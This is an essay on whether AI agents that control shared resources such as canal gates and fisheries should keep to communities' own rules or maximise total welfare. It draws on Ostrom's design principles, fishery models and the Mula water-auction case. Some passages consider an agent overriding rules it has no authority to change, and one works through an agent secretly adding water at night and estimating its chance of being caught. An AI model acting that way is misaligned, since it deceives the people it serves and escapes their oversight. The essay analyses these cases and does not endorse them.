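# Should AI agents that manage shared resources follow local rules or maximise total welfare?

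## Shared resources, local rules and the jobs an AI agent might be given

Fishing grounds, irrigation canals, aquifers and village power grids are resources that many people use and nobody can easily fence off. The people who depend on them have often worked out their own rules for sharing, and some of those rules have lasted for centuries. Some of these places are now starting to use software that can measure a resource and compute how best to divide it. An AI agent is a program, often built on a large language model, that observes a situation and chooses actions over time. The question is what such an agent should do when it can calculate a better outcome than the local rules allow.

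Suppose the farms in a village share one canal by rotation. Each farm gets water for a fixed number of hours a week, and an AI agent controls the gates. In a dry week, the agent calculates that giving the millet farmer's turn to a neighbour whose wheat is in flower would cause the millet farmer to lose half a tonne of grain but save two tonnes of wheat. The village would gain a tonne and a half, but under the rotation the water belongs to the millet farmer. These figures are invented, but the situation is plausible. *Smart water scheduling can save millions of cubic metres*, an August 2026 report by Amita Bhaduri, describes a study in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh that found savings of that size from scheduling canal water around crop needs.

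### Why shared resources need rules

In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1999) defined a common-pool resource as one that is difficult to keep people from using, and where what one person takes is no longer available to anyone else. Canals and fishing grounds fit this definition, but a radio broadcast does not, because one person listening to it leaves just as much for others.

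Open access is the state in which nobody limits use. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described this state in his 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons", where each herder gains the full value of one more animal on the pasture but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass. Hardin treated this as the fate of shared resources in general. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calls this the error that later research on the commons set out to correct, since many shared resources have a bounded group of users and rules of their own. In 1998 Hardin narrowed his claim to the "unmanaged commons", as *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) recounts.

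Ostrom and her colleagues quantified the problem in a laboratory game. Eight players each divide a stock of tokens between a safe outside job, which pays 5 cents a token, and a common pool. If the group puts a total of X tokens into the pool, the pool pays out 23X − 0.25X² cents, which the players share in proportion to what each put in. Each token in the pool therefore earns 23 − 0.25X cents, which falls as the group adds more tokens.

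After subtracting the 5 cents that each token could have earned outside, the group's gain from the pool is 18X − 0.25X². This peaks at 324 cents a round, when X = 36. But each player has reason to put in more, because the other seven bear most of the resulting fall in returns. A player with x tokens in the pool gains by adding more until 23 − 0.25X − 0.25x drops to 5. With eight identical players, that happens when each has put in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group gains only 128 cents. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

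Total welfare is the sum of the benefits to everyone affected. A social planner is a real or imagined decision-maker who chooses everyone's use of the resource to make that sum as large as possible. In the game, a planner would choose 36. In the village, a planner would skip the millet farmer if a tonne of grain counts the same whoever grows it. But some versions of total welfare give more weight to people who have less. If the millet farmer is poor enough that each tonne lost counts more than four times as much as a tonne saved next door, a planner would leave the rotation alone. An instruction to maximise total welfare is therefore incomplete until somebody has chosen the weights and decided whose benefits to include.

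The gap between 64 and 36 also overstates what a planner could add in most real places, because people who can talk to each other seldom stay in open access. Ostrom's group let six sets of players meet to decide on a joint limit and on fines for breaking it. The four sets that agreed on both earned 93% of the maximum on average, while the two that failed to agree earned 56%. The players knew the formula for the pool, which no fishing village does, so the 93% is not a forecast for real communities. Still, an agent considering departing from a local rule ought to compare its plan with what the community achieves under its rules, not with what would happen without any.

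### What a local institution consists of

A local institution is the set of rules, monitoring, penalties and decision procedures that the users of a resource made and apply themselves. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom describes spending weeks on case studies of irrigation systems, fisheries and forests, trying to find the particular rules that the long-lived systems had in common. There were none. What she did find, one level up in generality, were eight "design principles", which the surviving systems tended to share and the failed ones tended to lack:

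1. Clear boundaries. People know where the resource ends and who may draw on it. Of 33 organised groups of inshore fishers that the political scientist Edella Schlager studied, 30 admitted only residents of a nearby community.
2. Benefits in proportion to costs. A farmer who receives more water owes more labour, materials or money.
3. Collective choice. Most of the people whom a rule affects can take part in changing it.
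4. Monitoring. Those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small. Maine lobstermen who find a trap in the wrong place tie a rope on it as a warning, and are likely to destroy it if it turns up there again.
6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes close to home.
7. Recognition of the right to organise. Where officials refuse this, any disgruntled minority can call them in, and the group ends up needing unanimity to change anything.
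8. Nested layers, for large systems. The farmers on a field channel run that channel and send someone to the branch canal's organisation, which may in turn send someone to a committee in charge of the river intake.

Michael Cox coded 33 papers in which other researchers had checked these principles against their own cases. By the count in Ostrom's chapter, 24 papers supported the principles moderately or strongly, four were neutral and five were negative, one of them strongly. That is a good record for a generalisation about human institutions, but the principles only help to explain why some institutions last. A water rotation can last for a very long time without producing the largest possible harvest, so anyone defending the millet farmer's turn will need further arguments.

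*Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) sorts the rules inside an institution into three levels. Operational rules govern everyday conduct, such as whose turn it is to take water. Collective-choice rules settle who may change the operational rules and how, for instance by a majority vote at the farmers' spring meeting. Constitutional rules determine how that decision-making body is formed and what procedures it must follow. An AI agent that skips the millet farmer's turn breaks an operational rule, but it can propose a new rotation at the spring meeting without breaking any rule, because the collective-choice rules exist for that purpose.

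An agent told to follow the rules also has to find out what they are, and the written version may be a poor guide. McGinnis distinguishes rules on paper from rules in use, which are the ones people follow and enforce. *Warabandi*, the canal rotation of Pakistan and northern India, gives every farmer a day, a time and a duration on a fixed roster. Bandaragoda (1998), in *Design and Practice of Water Allocation Rules*, compared roster and practice on 22 small channels in Pakistan's Punjab and found that they differed substantially. According to FAO, the United Nations' food agency, the roster was meant to spread a shortage of water fairly but stopped doing so once the flow in the canals became variable. An hour's turn at half the flow delivers half the water. An agent that enforced the printed roster to the minute might undo adjustments that farmers had made for good reasons.

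Sometimes local rules are not written down, and no single person knows them all. Ostrom cites old irrigation systems in Iran and Switzerland where the farmers along each stretch of canal agreed perfectly on the order and length of their turns, but nobody knew the sequence for the whole system.

Local rules can also be more flexible than a simple rotation. In a study of 43 irrigation systems, Shui Yan Tang found that many change their rules with the supply. When water is plentiful, farmers take it whenever they like. In middling seasons they rotate. In a severe shortage, some systems let a special water distributor decide, who may give water to the farmers whose crops need it most, provided the system allows those crops. In a village with a rule like that, sending the water to the flowering wheat might not break the rules. The community may already have provided for the case, which is worth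 checking before asking whether an agent may override a local rule (depart from it because it calculates a better outcome).

### Four jobs for an agent

The instructions "follow the rules" and "maximise total welfare" mean different things depending on the agent's job. The agent might act for one user, allocate the resource among all users, monitor them, or give advice.

An agent might act for one user, for example by deciding when a single farm should irrigate. Following the rules would then mean taking water only during the owner's turn and doing as well as possible for the owner within it. Maximising total welfare would mean giving up the owner's water whenever a neighbour could use it better, and few owners would pay for an agent that did that. In practice, the agent's most likely goal is the owner's profit rather than either of these. If every farm had such an agent and no rule restrained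 them, theory would predict overuse like that in the token game, with 64 tokens in the pool. For now, people do much of this work themselves, even where the equipment is in place. *Exploring technology adoption and integration into irrigation decisions amongst farmers* (Egbebiyi, 2026) studied 45 Jordanian farms that had adopted "smart" irrigation. Only 4.4% had worked out the values needed for scientific scheduling, such as how much water their soil can hold. The rest relied on rules of thumb and trial and error.

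The two instructions conflict for the agent that allocates water at the village gates. Following the rules sends the water to the millet, and maximising the unweighted harvest sends it to the wheat. Computer systems that allocate water are also planned at a much larger scale. Nawel Serdouni, in *Kanalen uit jaren 50 worden slim in Marokko*, reported in September 2026 on plans for Béni Moussa, an irrigation district of 69,600 hectares in Morocco, parts of which still run on equipment from the 1950s. People chose the system and its contractor, but automatic gates and software will decide in real time how much water flows to each part of the district. Serdouni writes of software, not AI, but the job is the same. Local rules could still govern how farmers share the water once it reaches their area.

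A monitoring agent that follows local rules reports breaches and applies the community's penalties. An agent that maximised welfare might ignore a farmer who took water that nobody else could have used, or it might press for much heavier fines. Ostrom found that in many self-organised systems the penalty for a first offence is so low that it hardly changes the profit from cheating. Such a penalty is a weak deterrent, but she explains that the offender learns from it that others noticed and are still willing to extend their trust.

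Monitoring and allocation also depend on each other in a way that is easy to miss. Under a rotation only two people need to watch the canal at any moment, which keeps the cost of monitoring low. If an allocating agent reshuffles the turns every day, neighbours can no longer tell a theft from an instruction, and the village may come to need a guard that it did not need before. A calculation that counts only tonnes of grain would leave out this cost. (Whether outside control also weakens people's own restraint, which economists call crowding out, is a separate question with its own evidence.)

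An AI agent that only gives advice does not control the canal gates, so it cannot override the local rules. Following those rules would mean recommending the best use of each turn under the present rotation, while maximising total welfare could mean recommending a different rotation. Advice can still shift water from one person to another. Head-end farmers, whose land is nearest the canal's source, can take water before tail-end farmers at the far end. If only the head-end farmers receive a forecast of shortage, they have a reason to fill their fields early.

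*WaterCopilot* (Vickneswaran, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented recent example in water, an AI adviser for the Limpopo River basin, which Botswana, Mozambique, South Africa and Zimbabwe share. The International Water Management Institute (IWMI), a research organisation, built it with Microsoft. When a water manager types a question in English, Portuguese or French, a language model chooses whether to search a library of policy documents and studies or query live databases on rainfall, river flow and reservoir levels. It then writes an answer with its sources. The system also raises an alert when the flow is at risk of dropping below the level that the river's ecosystem needs. Representatives of the four countries learned to use it at a two-day workshop in Mozambique, according to WaterTech Online's *AI-powered tools to manage water in Africa*.

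WaterCopilot decides which data to fetch, how to summarise them and when to raise an alarm, but people still release and allocate the water. That seems wise given its test results. On 30 questions it scored 0.79 out of 1 for faithfulness, a measure of how far an answer rests on the material retrieved, so a fair amount of what it wrote lacked that support. Vickneswaran and colleagues also list eight other language-model systems for water. These answer questions, write code, run hydrological models or draft emergency plans, and none is described as dividing water among users. Judging by these examples, language-model systems in the water sector are mostly advisory. Systems with automatic gates, like the Moroccan kind, are closer to allocating water.

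The ecosystem alerts also show how much depends on who is counted in total welfare. The village's harvest total leaves out the river's fish and the farmers downstream in the next country.

### Who appointed the agent

Human guards and water distributors differ in whom they answer to, and Ostrom's account suggests that this affects how they work. On government-owned canals, guards normally draw a monthly wage regardless of the system's condition or the farmers' opinion of them. In some self-organised systems in South India, the guard goes from farm to farm at harvest time to collect a share of the crop, which gives every farmer a regular chance to judge the work. An AI agent needs no wage, but somebody sets its goal, pays for it and can switch it off. In Béni Moussa, a regional state office selected the contractor. According to IWMI, the Limpopo Watercourse Commission, a body of the four basin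 states, adopted the digital model of the basin on which WaterCopilot runs. Neither arrangement makes the system answerable to individual irrigators as Ostrom's fourth principle describes, although a state may have good reasons to consider interests beyond theirs.

The appointment also limits what the agent may properly do. Schlager and Ostrom divided property in a shared resource into five rights: to enter it, to take from it, to manage it (which includes regulating how others use it), to exclude people from it, and to sell or lease any of these. A farmer may hold only the rights to enter and to take, and an agent working for that farmer then has no standing to rearrange the turns, however good its calculations. A farmers' association with management rights could tell its agent to depart from the rotation in a drought, and the agent would then be following the rules when it skipped the millet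 farmer. If a state office appoints the agent, "the rules" may mean the office's schedule, the village's rotation, or both, and somebody has to decide which comes first. In the village at the start, the agent's authority depends on what the farmers agreed when they handed over the gates. If they asked it only to run the rotation, it has no authority to change the turns.

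## The case for maximising total welfare

Someone who favours maximising total welfare can accept that the agent has no authority to change the turns and still think the rotation is a mistake. In the invented village, following it in a dry week loses a tonne and a half of grain. Whoever controls the gates decides who gets water, even when following the rotation. The farmers made the rule themselves, which explains why it exists but, on this view, gives no reason to accept a loss the agent could prevent.

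Maximising total welfare also takes into account people who had no say in the local rules. Farmers downstream do not attend the village's spring meeting, and neither do the people who will draw on the same aquifer in forty years. A rule that suits everyone at the meeting can still be a bad one when these people's interests are counted.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

A planner could add up everyone's benefits or, say, look after the worst-off person first. The best-known argument for adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It builds on expected utility theory, in which a person with consistent preferences over gambles acts as if each outcome had a number (its utility) and chooses the gamble with the highest average utility. Harsanyi assumed that every member of a group has consistent preferences, and that the planner's ranking of outcomes for the group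 is consistent in the same way. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two options, the planner is too. Together, these assumptions imply that the planner ranks options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the planner also prefers one option to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference, all the weights are positive.

An example with two farmers shows why a planner would rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. Both farmers want the last irrigation turn of the season. On each farmer's own scale, getting the whole turn is worth 1 and getting none of it is worth 0, so tossing a coin for it is worth ½ to each. Suppose that some way of splitting the water is also worth exactly ½ to each farmer, for certain. Both farmers are then indifferent between the split and the coin toss, so the planner must be too. A consistent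 planner values the coin toss at the average of its two possible results, in each of which one farmer gets everything. The planner must therefore give the split that same value, with no bonus for being equal. A ranking that never awards such bonuses is a weighted sum of the farmers' welfare.

Maximising total welfare often still means sharing. Half a turn of water usually gives a dry field more than half the benefit of a full one. In that case, splitting the turn is worth more than ½ to each farmer, and the total is larger than if one farmer got the whole turn. The total in the theorem is a sum of utilities, not tonnes of grain.

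Critics have mostly attacked the consistency that Harsanyi required of the planner. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that tossing a coin for something indivisible seems fairer than simply giving it to one person, yet a planner who weights both people equally and maximises the sum ranks the two options equally. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by asking what someone would choose if they were equally likely to be anyone in the group, which requires comparing one person's utility with another's. An agent at the canal gates cannot measure this, so it would probably use tonnes or money as a stand-in, perhaps with an adjustment for poverty. The argument seems stronger as a reason to count everybody than as a formula that an agent could apply.

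### Whose goals the agent serves

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make a similar point about AI. They call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on others. A socially aligned system pursues goals that fit those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. The two kinds of alignment differ when the system causes externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation.

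Social alignment can apply to groups of different sizes. In one of their examples, an AI system that serves the collective interest of a corporation's workers, shareholders and suppliers is socially aligned at the level of that corporation, even as it takes market share from a rival. Similarly, an agent that follows a village's water rotation is aligned at the level of that village, even if the village's canal empties the river before it reaches the next one.

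Korinek and Balwit treat complete social alignment as a benchmark that is unattainable in practice, because people disagree and no general method turns their separate preferences into a consistent ranking of every option. They would have AI systems follow the rankings that society broadly agrees on, such as that saving lives is good, rather than maximise total welfare, and would leave the rest to governance. They also warn that an altruist who acts on a mistaken idea of what society wants becomes a dictator, particularly where no democratic process can correct the mistake.

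An agent that skips the millet farmer's turn for the good of the village is open to that charge. A supporter of maximisation could rightly reply that almost everyone agrees waste is bad, but the villagers may all prefer a larger harvest and still disagree about whether the millet farmer should lose a turn to produce it.

### A fishery with numbers

A model makes it easier to see how much an override could gain or lose. The standard fisheries model goes back to a 1954 paper by the economist H. Scott Gordon, who argued that without clear ownership, competition among fishers eliminates the profit the resource could yield. *Building integrated models in environmental and natural resource economics* credits that argument with leading to individual tradable quotas, shares of the permitted catch that fishers can buy and sell.

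Let S be the stock of fish in tonnes and K the largest stock the water can support. Each year the stock grows by rS(1 − S/K), where r is the rate at which a small stock multiplies. The catch is qES, where E is fishing effort (such as the number of boats) and q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. Suppose K = 100, r = 0.4 and q = 0.01. Suppose also that a tonne of fish sells for 10 and a unit of effort costs 2.

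The stock is steady when growth equals catch, which gives S = K(1 − qE/r), as derived in lecture slides from the University of Helsinki. Here the steady stock is 100 − 2.5E, and the yearly catch is E − 0.025E². Multiplying the catch by the price and subtracting the cost of effort gives a profit of 8E − 0.25E², a curve with the same shape as the one in Ostrom's token game.

| | Effort | Stock | Catch | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
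|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 16 | 60 | 9.6 | 96 | 32 | 64 |
| Highest catch | 20 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Local rule | 22 | 45 | 9.9 | 99 | 44 | 55 |
| Open access | 32 | 20 | 6.4 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

Under open access, boats keep joining until no profit is left, which happens at an effort of 32. A planner would choose an effort of 16 and earn 64. If the village's own rule holds effort at 22, the village earns 55, or 86% of the maximum, so overriding the rule can gain at most 9.

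The gain of 9 consists of 12 saved on effort minus 3 lost in sales, since the planner would land slightly less fish than the local rule does. A gain of that size therefore depends on the fishers having other uses, worth 2 per unit, for the six units of effort they withdraw. If they have no other work, the true cost of their effort may be much lower. If it is below 0.5 per unit, cutting effort from 22 to 16 would make the village worse off.

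The override also carries a risk, because fishers may stop respecting any limit once the agent has broken theirs. Effort could then return to the open-access level, where profit is zero. If the chance of this is p, the override earns 64(1 − p) on average, which beats the certain 55 only if p is below 9/64, or about 14%. More generally, the highest tolerable risk is the gain from a successful override divided by the difference between the optimal profit and the profit after a failed override. If a failed override raised effort only to 28, where the profit is also 28, the agent could accept a risk of up to 9/36, or 25%.

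These calculations compare steady states and leave out the years between them. *The Gordon-Schaefer Model* (Eide, 2011) describes the model as a static comparison with a constant price and a constant cost per unit of effort. When the agent first cuts effort from 22 to 16, the stock is still 45 tonnes, so the boats catch only 7.2 tonnes and the profit falls from 55 to 40. If we step the equations forward a year at a time, the fishers earn less than 55 for five years. The later gains take until the thirteenth year to make up for the early losses, and discounting (counting future income for less than present income) would push that date back further. A household that lives from one catch to the next may not be able to wait that long, though fishers with savings might be glad to.

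### Gains that researchers have estimated

Estimates from real canals, fisheries and rivers suggest that better allocation is often worthwhile. But none of them comes from a case where an agent overrode a working rule that the users had made.

The canal study in Chhattisgarh is the closest to the invented village. Agrawal, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an efficient and optimized irrigation plan under varying water-supply regimes*, worked out how much rain and canal water rice growers could count on in three years out of four, and fitted the canal releases to what the crop still needed. Their plan cut the required depth of water from 32.9 mm to 7.4 mm, saving about 0.62 million cubic metres, which is less than the "millions" in the headline of Bhaduri's report. On 243 hectares that have both canal water and boreholes, farmers would no longer need to pump groundwater.

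The plan is a calculation, not a record of how the canal performed under it. The schedules it would replace may not be the farmers' own. Bhaduri describes Indian canals as often running on fixed timetables or administrative convenience, and few defenders of local rules would want to protect schedules like these.

The largest figures come from fisheries. In *Global fishery prospects under contrasting management regimes* (2016), Costello, Ovando and colleagues modelled 4,713 fisheries that account for 78% of the world's reported catch. According to a summary reprinted by the trade outlet FiskerForum, sound reforms could raise the yearly catch by more than 16 million tonnes and yearly profit by $53 billion, and the median fishery would recover in less than ten years. These gains are relative to business as usual, in which many stocks keep declining. Compared with today, the gains are 8 million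 tonnes and $36 billion, according to the conservation group Oceana's *"Commonsense" Fisheries Management Changes Could Generate Billions in Profits* (2016).

This is a strong argument where later users are concerned, since much of the benefit comes from fish that would otherwise not exist. It is less clearly an argument against local rules, because the reforms Costello and colleagues have in mind include "individual or communal access rights", so a village that controls its own fishing ground could be an example of the reform. The baseline is also a problem. Mangin, Costello and colleagues (2018), in *Are fishery management upgrades worth the cost?*, used the same database and sorted catches into three groups: those under catch shares (which include allocation by communities), those with formal stock assessments, and everything else, which they loosely label open access. A village with effective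 rules that no database had recorded would presumably fall into the last group, and the model would then count gains the village had already made as benefits of reform.

Evidence also comes from accounts kept by fishers. Liese and Crosson (2023), in *Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management regimes*, compared two similar reef fisheries in the south-eastern United States, one with tradable quotas and one with trip limits and closed seasons. The fishery with quotas earned substantially more from the resource after costs. Here too, the less profitable rules were conventional regulations, not rules the fishers had devised themselves.

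For water, the best estimate comes from Australia's southern Murray–Darling Basin, where farmers can trade their yearly rights to river water. Rafey (2023), in *Droughts, Deluges, and (River) Diversions*, estimated how each farm's output depends on its water and compared output under the original rights with output after trading. Trade raised output by 4–6% between 2007 and 2015, which was worth as much as avoiding an 8–12% cut in everyone's water. In Rafey's 2020 draft, the gains reached 8–12% of the value of production where water was scarce and were often indistinguishable from zero where it was plentiful. An agent that overrode a rotation every season would therefore take the same risk each time for a benefit that comes mainly in droughts.

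In Australia, the sellers also consented to the sales that produced the gains. In the invented village, the wheat farmer could offer the millet farmer a tonne of grain for the turn. That trade would leave the millet farmer half a tonne better off and the wheat farmer a tonne better off, and it would produce the harvest the planner wanted. An override would produce the same harvest but leave the millet farmer half a tonne worse off.

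Even voluntary trades can hurt people who take no part in them. Ferguson and Kashner (2025), in *Local Economic Spillovers from Water Trade*, studied towns in the same basin, where farmers who sell water instead of growing a crop stop hiring contractors and buying seed. Their preliminary estimate puts the average loss to communities at about $250 million a year. They also find that residents' willingness to pay to keep water in the area averages around a quarter of its market price. Neither figure appears in a total of farm output. Anyone who wants to maximise total welfare has to include these losses, because the residents' interests count too. The total an agent can easily compute may therefore be some way from the one it should maximise.

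### When money is a poor measure of need

An agent may not be able to get round the problem of comparing utilities by looking at what people will pay. The farmer who bids most for an hour of water presumably gains most from it, so selling to the highest bidder ought to produce the largest total welfare. But that reasoning appears to have failed for the irrigated orchards of Mula, a town in the dry south-east of Spain.

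From 1244 until 1966, farmers in Mula bought their river water at auction. By the 1950s the auction took place every Friday, and each unit gave the buyer the right to three hours of the canal's flow, about 432,000 litres. Buyers paid in cash on the day. In August 1966 the town replaced the auction with a fixed quota. Every three weeks each plot received water in proportion to its size, and farmers paid a small fee at the end of the year.

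*The Illiquidity of Water Markets* (Donna and Espín-Sánchez, 2026) compared water markets with quotas for 24 farmers who grew only apricots. Apricot trees need water most between early May and early August, which was also when the price peaked and many farmers had little money left from the previous year's harvest. Farmers who owned property in town had rental income and bought water when the trees needed it. Those without such property bought more of their water before and after the critical weeks, when it was cheaper, and lost some of it to evaporation. Donna told the University of Miami that the two researchers had expected to confirm that markets outperform quotas.

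No records exist of the apricot harvests before and after the change, so the comparison relies on a model. Donna and Espín-Sánchez estimated how water affects fruit production using only the wealthy farmers' purchases, because a shortage of cash never distorted them. They then used this estimate to calculate what all 24 farmers would have produced under different ways of sharing the same water. The figures are in pesetas per tree per year.

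| | Poor farmers | Wealthy farmers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 313 | 412 | 371 |
| Quota as in Mula | 387 | 399 | 394 |
| Each unit to the driest plot | 389 | 406 | 399 |

The quota raised the total by about 6% over the auction. Poor farmers gained 23% and wealthy farmers lost 3%. Equal treatment alone does not explain the result, because a quota that handed out the same water at random would have scored only 314. The rotation helped because it sent water to the plots that had gone longest without it, and nobody had to measure the soil. It achieved more than four-fifths of the possible improvement. A planner with perfect information about soil moisture could have added only another 1.2%.

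Mula complicates both sides' arguments about overriding local rules. An agent that inferred value from bids would have sent the summer water to the farmers with rental income, which is a warning against that method. But the case does not count against maximising welfare as such, because total production went up. The auction was also a local institution. It began after Castile's army conquered the town and took over its water rights, and it lasted for seven centuries, although by the end a different rule would have done better for at least some of the farmers. This suggests that a rule's age is weak evidence that it serves its users well. The change also needed no outside optimiser, since the farmers' union negotiated it with the owners of the water and borrowed money to buy them out.

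The result may not extend far beyond those 24 farmers. More than 500 farmers could take part in the auctions, and Donna and Espín-Sánchez point out that those who also grew oranges had winter income to spend on summer water. They also assume that poor and wealthy farmers were equally productive given the same water, which they cannot test directly. When they let productivity rise with wealth, the quota's advantage shrank but did not disappear, even in the most extreme case.

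### Planners that expect a reaction

In the fishery calculation, the agent estimated the chance that people would stop cooperating, which many models of an ideal planner leave out. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contracting and the Commons* traces this omission to the economist Arthur Pigou, whose tradition treats the ideal solution as clear and its implementation as secondary. A planner of this kind assumes that people's behaviour is fixed, so it sets effort at 16, expects a profit of 64, and overrides the local rule every time, because 64 is more than 55.

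A planner that accounts for people's reactions has to consider who loses. Suppose that each unit of effort is one family's boat. Under the village's rule, 22 boats earn 2.5 each. If the agent allows only 16 boats, those earn 4 each and the other six families earn nothing from fishing. The 16 families gain 24 in total and the six lose 15, for a net gain of 9. The six families have a reason to fight the decision or to fish at night. The larger stock gives them another, because an extra boat would now earn 4 instead of 2.5. The agent could have the 16 families compensate the six and still be 9 better off in total, but somebody would have to collect the payments.

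So the optimum is harder to police than the rule it replaces, and policing costs money. Mangin and colleagues cite a study of 26 mostly rich countries, which in 1999 spent an average of 6% of the value of their catch on managing fisheries, ranging from nothing to 70%. In the model, the override gains about 9% of the value of the catch. That gain would disappear if enforcing the lower limit cost that much more than the village spends on enforcing its own. Mangin and colleagues find that reform is worth its cost for most countries, but they measure the gains largely against weak management. People may also drop their own restraint when an outsider sets the limit, as villagers in a Colombian field experiment did.

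A planner that allows for all this will often follow the local rule because of the consequences of breaking it. Predicting people's reactions well enough to make that judgement is hard, although researchers have begun to train AI planners on records of how people behave.

The agent would still override a local rule in some cases, such as when the rule achieves little or when fishing harms outsiders. If the village held effort at 28 instead of 22, its profit would be 28, and an override would be worth trying as long as the chance of a complete breakdown stayed below 36/64, or 56%. Harm to outsiders also strengthens the case for an override. If each unit of effort did damage worth 2 to a neighbouring village, perhaps by catching its young fish, the best level of effort would fall to 12, with a total of 36 for the two villages. The local rule would yield only 11, and open access would mean a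 loss of 64. The agent could then accept a 25% chance of breakdown, compared with 14% when it counted the village alone. The case for maximising welfare is probably most persuasive here, since the neighbours never agreed to the rule.

If the agent keeps to the rotation only because of how people would react, it has no reason to keep to it when nobody will notice. It could run the wheat farmer's gate for ten extra minutes at night and tell no one. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick acknowledged this problem in 1874, conceding that on utilitarian principles it may sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to advocate openly.

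A supporter can answer that an AI agent should choose a policy rather than a single act, because the same software may run in many villages. If each of 100 villages independently had a 1% chance of discovering secret overrides, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one found out. Farmers everywhere might then stop trusting the gates. That is a good reason for a widely used agent to keep to the rules, but the reason is weaker for an agent that serves a single village and is unlikely to be caught. Farmers who knew that their agent reasoned this way would need to watch it as they watch each other.

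## The case for following the community's rules

An agent that kept to the rotation whether or not anyone was looking would spare the farmers the work of monitoring it. They could still check it by comparing the gates with the roster, whereas checking a welfare calculation would require the agent's crop model and all its data. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) argues more generally that people can assess prescribed conduct as it happens, but outcomes often come late and are hard to attribute.

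Sileno and Zurek model a norm as a limit on what an agent may do and a value as something for it to increase. The agent picks the action with the highest value among those the norms allow. For a pure maximiser, the norms allow everything. In the village, a rule-following agent could still optimise by finding leaks, timing the gates so that less water soaks away, and telling farmers how best to use their turns. How far it may go depends on the default somebody chooses for actions the rules don't mention. The agent may send water left over from a turn to the wheat if everything not forbidden is acceptable, but it has to let that water run past if only expressly permitted actions are.

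Such limits will sometimes rule out the most valuable action, as they do in the dry week. There are four arguments for accepting this, based on knowledge, legitimacy, stability and diversity. They rest on different premises, so one argument may support a village's rules when another does not.

### Knowledge the agent may lack

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner can gather all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns particular places and moments and is spread among many people. The political scientist James C. Scott made a similar case about practical skill in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Someone who has worked a field for years knows how it drains, but often can't put that knowledge into words. Scott described officials who lost much of this knowledge when they redesigned forests and farms to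 make them easier to administer.

For a water agent, the argument needs three premises: the farmers have adjusted their rule over many seasons, so it reflects facts about the canal and about each other; the agent's model leaves out some of these facts; and the agent cannot tell from its own calculation which ones are missing. In the invented village, the millet farmer's turn might also refill a well from which three households drink. If the model left out the well, the agent would overstate the gain from skipping that turn and would not detect the error.

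*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that protects people who don't know why it works. Some Latin American groups add a handful of ash when they cook maize, and generally can give no reason except tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can kill. An optimiser with no data on niacin would leave out the ash to save effort, and the harm would take time to appear.

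Hayek's own remedy in 1945 was the market price, not custom, although he later defended inherited rules as well. A more serious difficulty is that the argument depends on the agent's ignorance, which sensors and conversation can reduce. Somebody could simply tell the agent about the well. Nor does a rule's survival prove that it contains any knowledge. Köster and colleagues point out that a learner would find it hard to tell useful food taboos from arbitrary ones. So the argument gives an agent good reason to ask questions before overriding a rule and to distrust small predicted gains. It gives much less reason to obey a rule whose effects the agent and the farmers both understand. (Irrigation in Bali and Nepal provides field evidence on how much outside planners miss.)

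### The right to decide

The argument from legitimacy would apply even to an agent that knew everything. It holds that people who depend on a resource have a claim to govern it, and that this claim covers imperfect decisions, because a right to make only the best decision would leave them nothing to decide. On this view, an agent that overrides the farmers' rotation takes the decision away from them, even if it increases the harvest.

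The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a demanding test of how much weight such a claim should have against a better calculation. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the underlying puzzle as whether anything can justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority earns its standing by helping people act on reasons they already have. Under his "normal justification thesis", a rule binds someone if they would conform better to those reasons by following it than by following their own judgement. He adds an "independence condition", which requires that acting on the right reasons matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. When both conditions hold, the rule replaces the person's own weighing of the case. For example, a farmer who accepts a water master's ruling follows it instead of weighing it against the state of the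 wheat.

A better-informed agent seems exempt from the rule. If its calculation tracks the relevant reasons more closely than the rotation does, it would do worse by following the rotation. Raz accepted such exceptions for people. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he suggested that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. He also gave an example that favours local users: someone who has spent a lifetime beside a river may not be subject to the government's authority on conserving it.

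But the agent at the gates has no crop of its own. The reasons at stake are the farmers', so Raz's test should compare how well the farmers do under the rotation with how well they do under the agent's judgement. On this reading, the test could even make the agent the authority, because its directions would bind the farmers if they would serve their own reasons better by following them.

One obstacle is that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises Raz's account over this requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, and explains it as being able to form reliable beliefs about the authority's legitimacy. Farmers can judge a rotation they have lived with for thirty years, but few could judge a crop model in its first season. That would change as the agent built up a record.

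Coordination is another reason for even a well-informed agent to follow the rules. Farmers plant, hire help and lend each other pumps on the assumption that water will come on a certain day, and much of the rotation's value comes from everyone using the same one. Suppose 20 farms each had an agent that left the roster in 5% of weeks, whenever it judged itself better informed. If the agents did so independently, all 20 would keep to the roster in only about 36% of weeks. Farmers could then no longer plan around the roster, even though each departure might look sensible by itself. This reason is weaker for a single agent that controls every gate and announces a new schedule in good time, because the new schedule could coordinate the farmers as well as the old one did.

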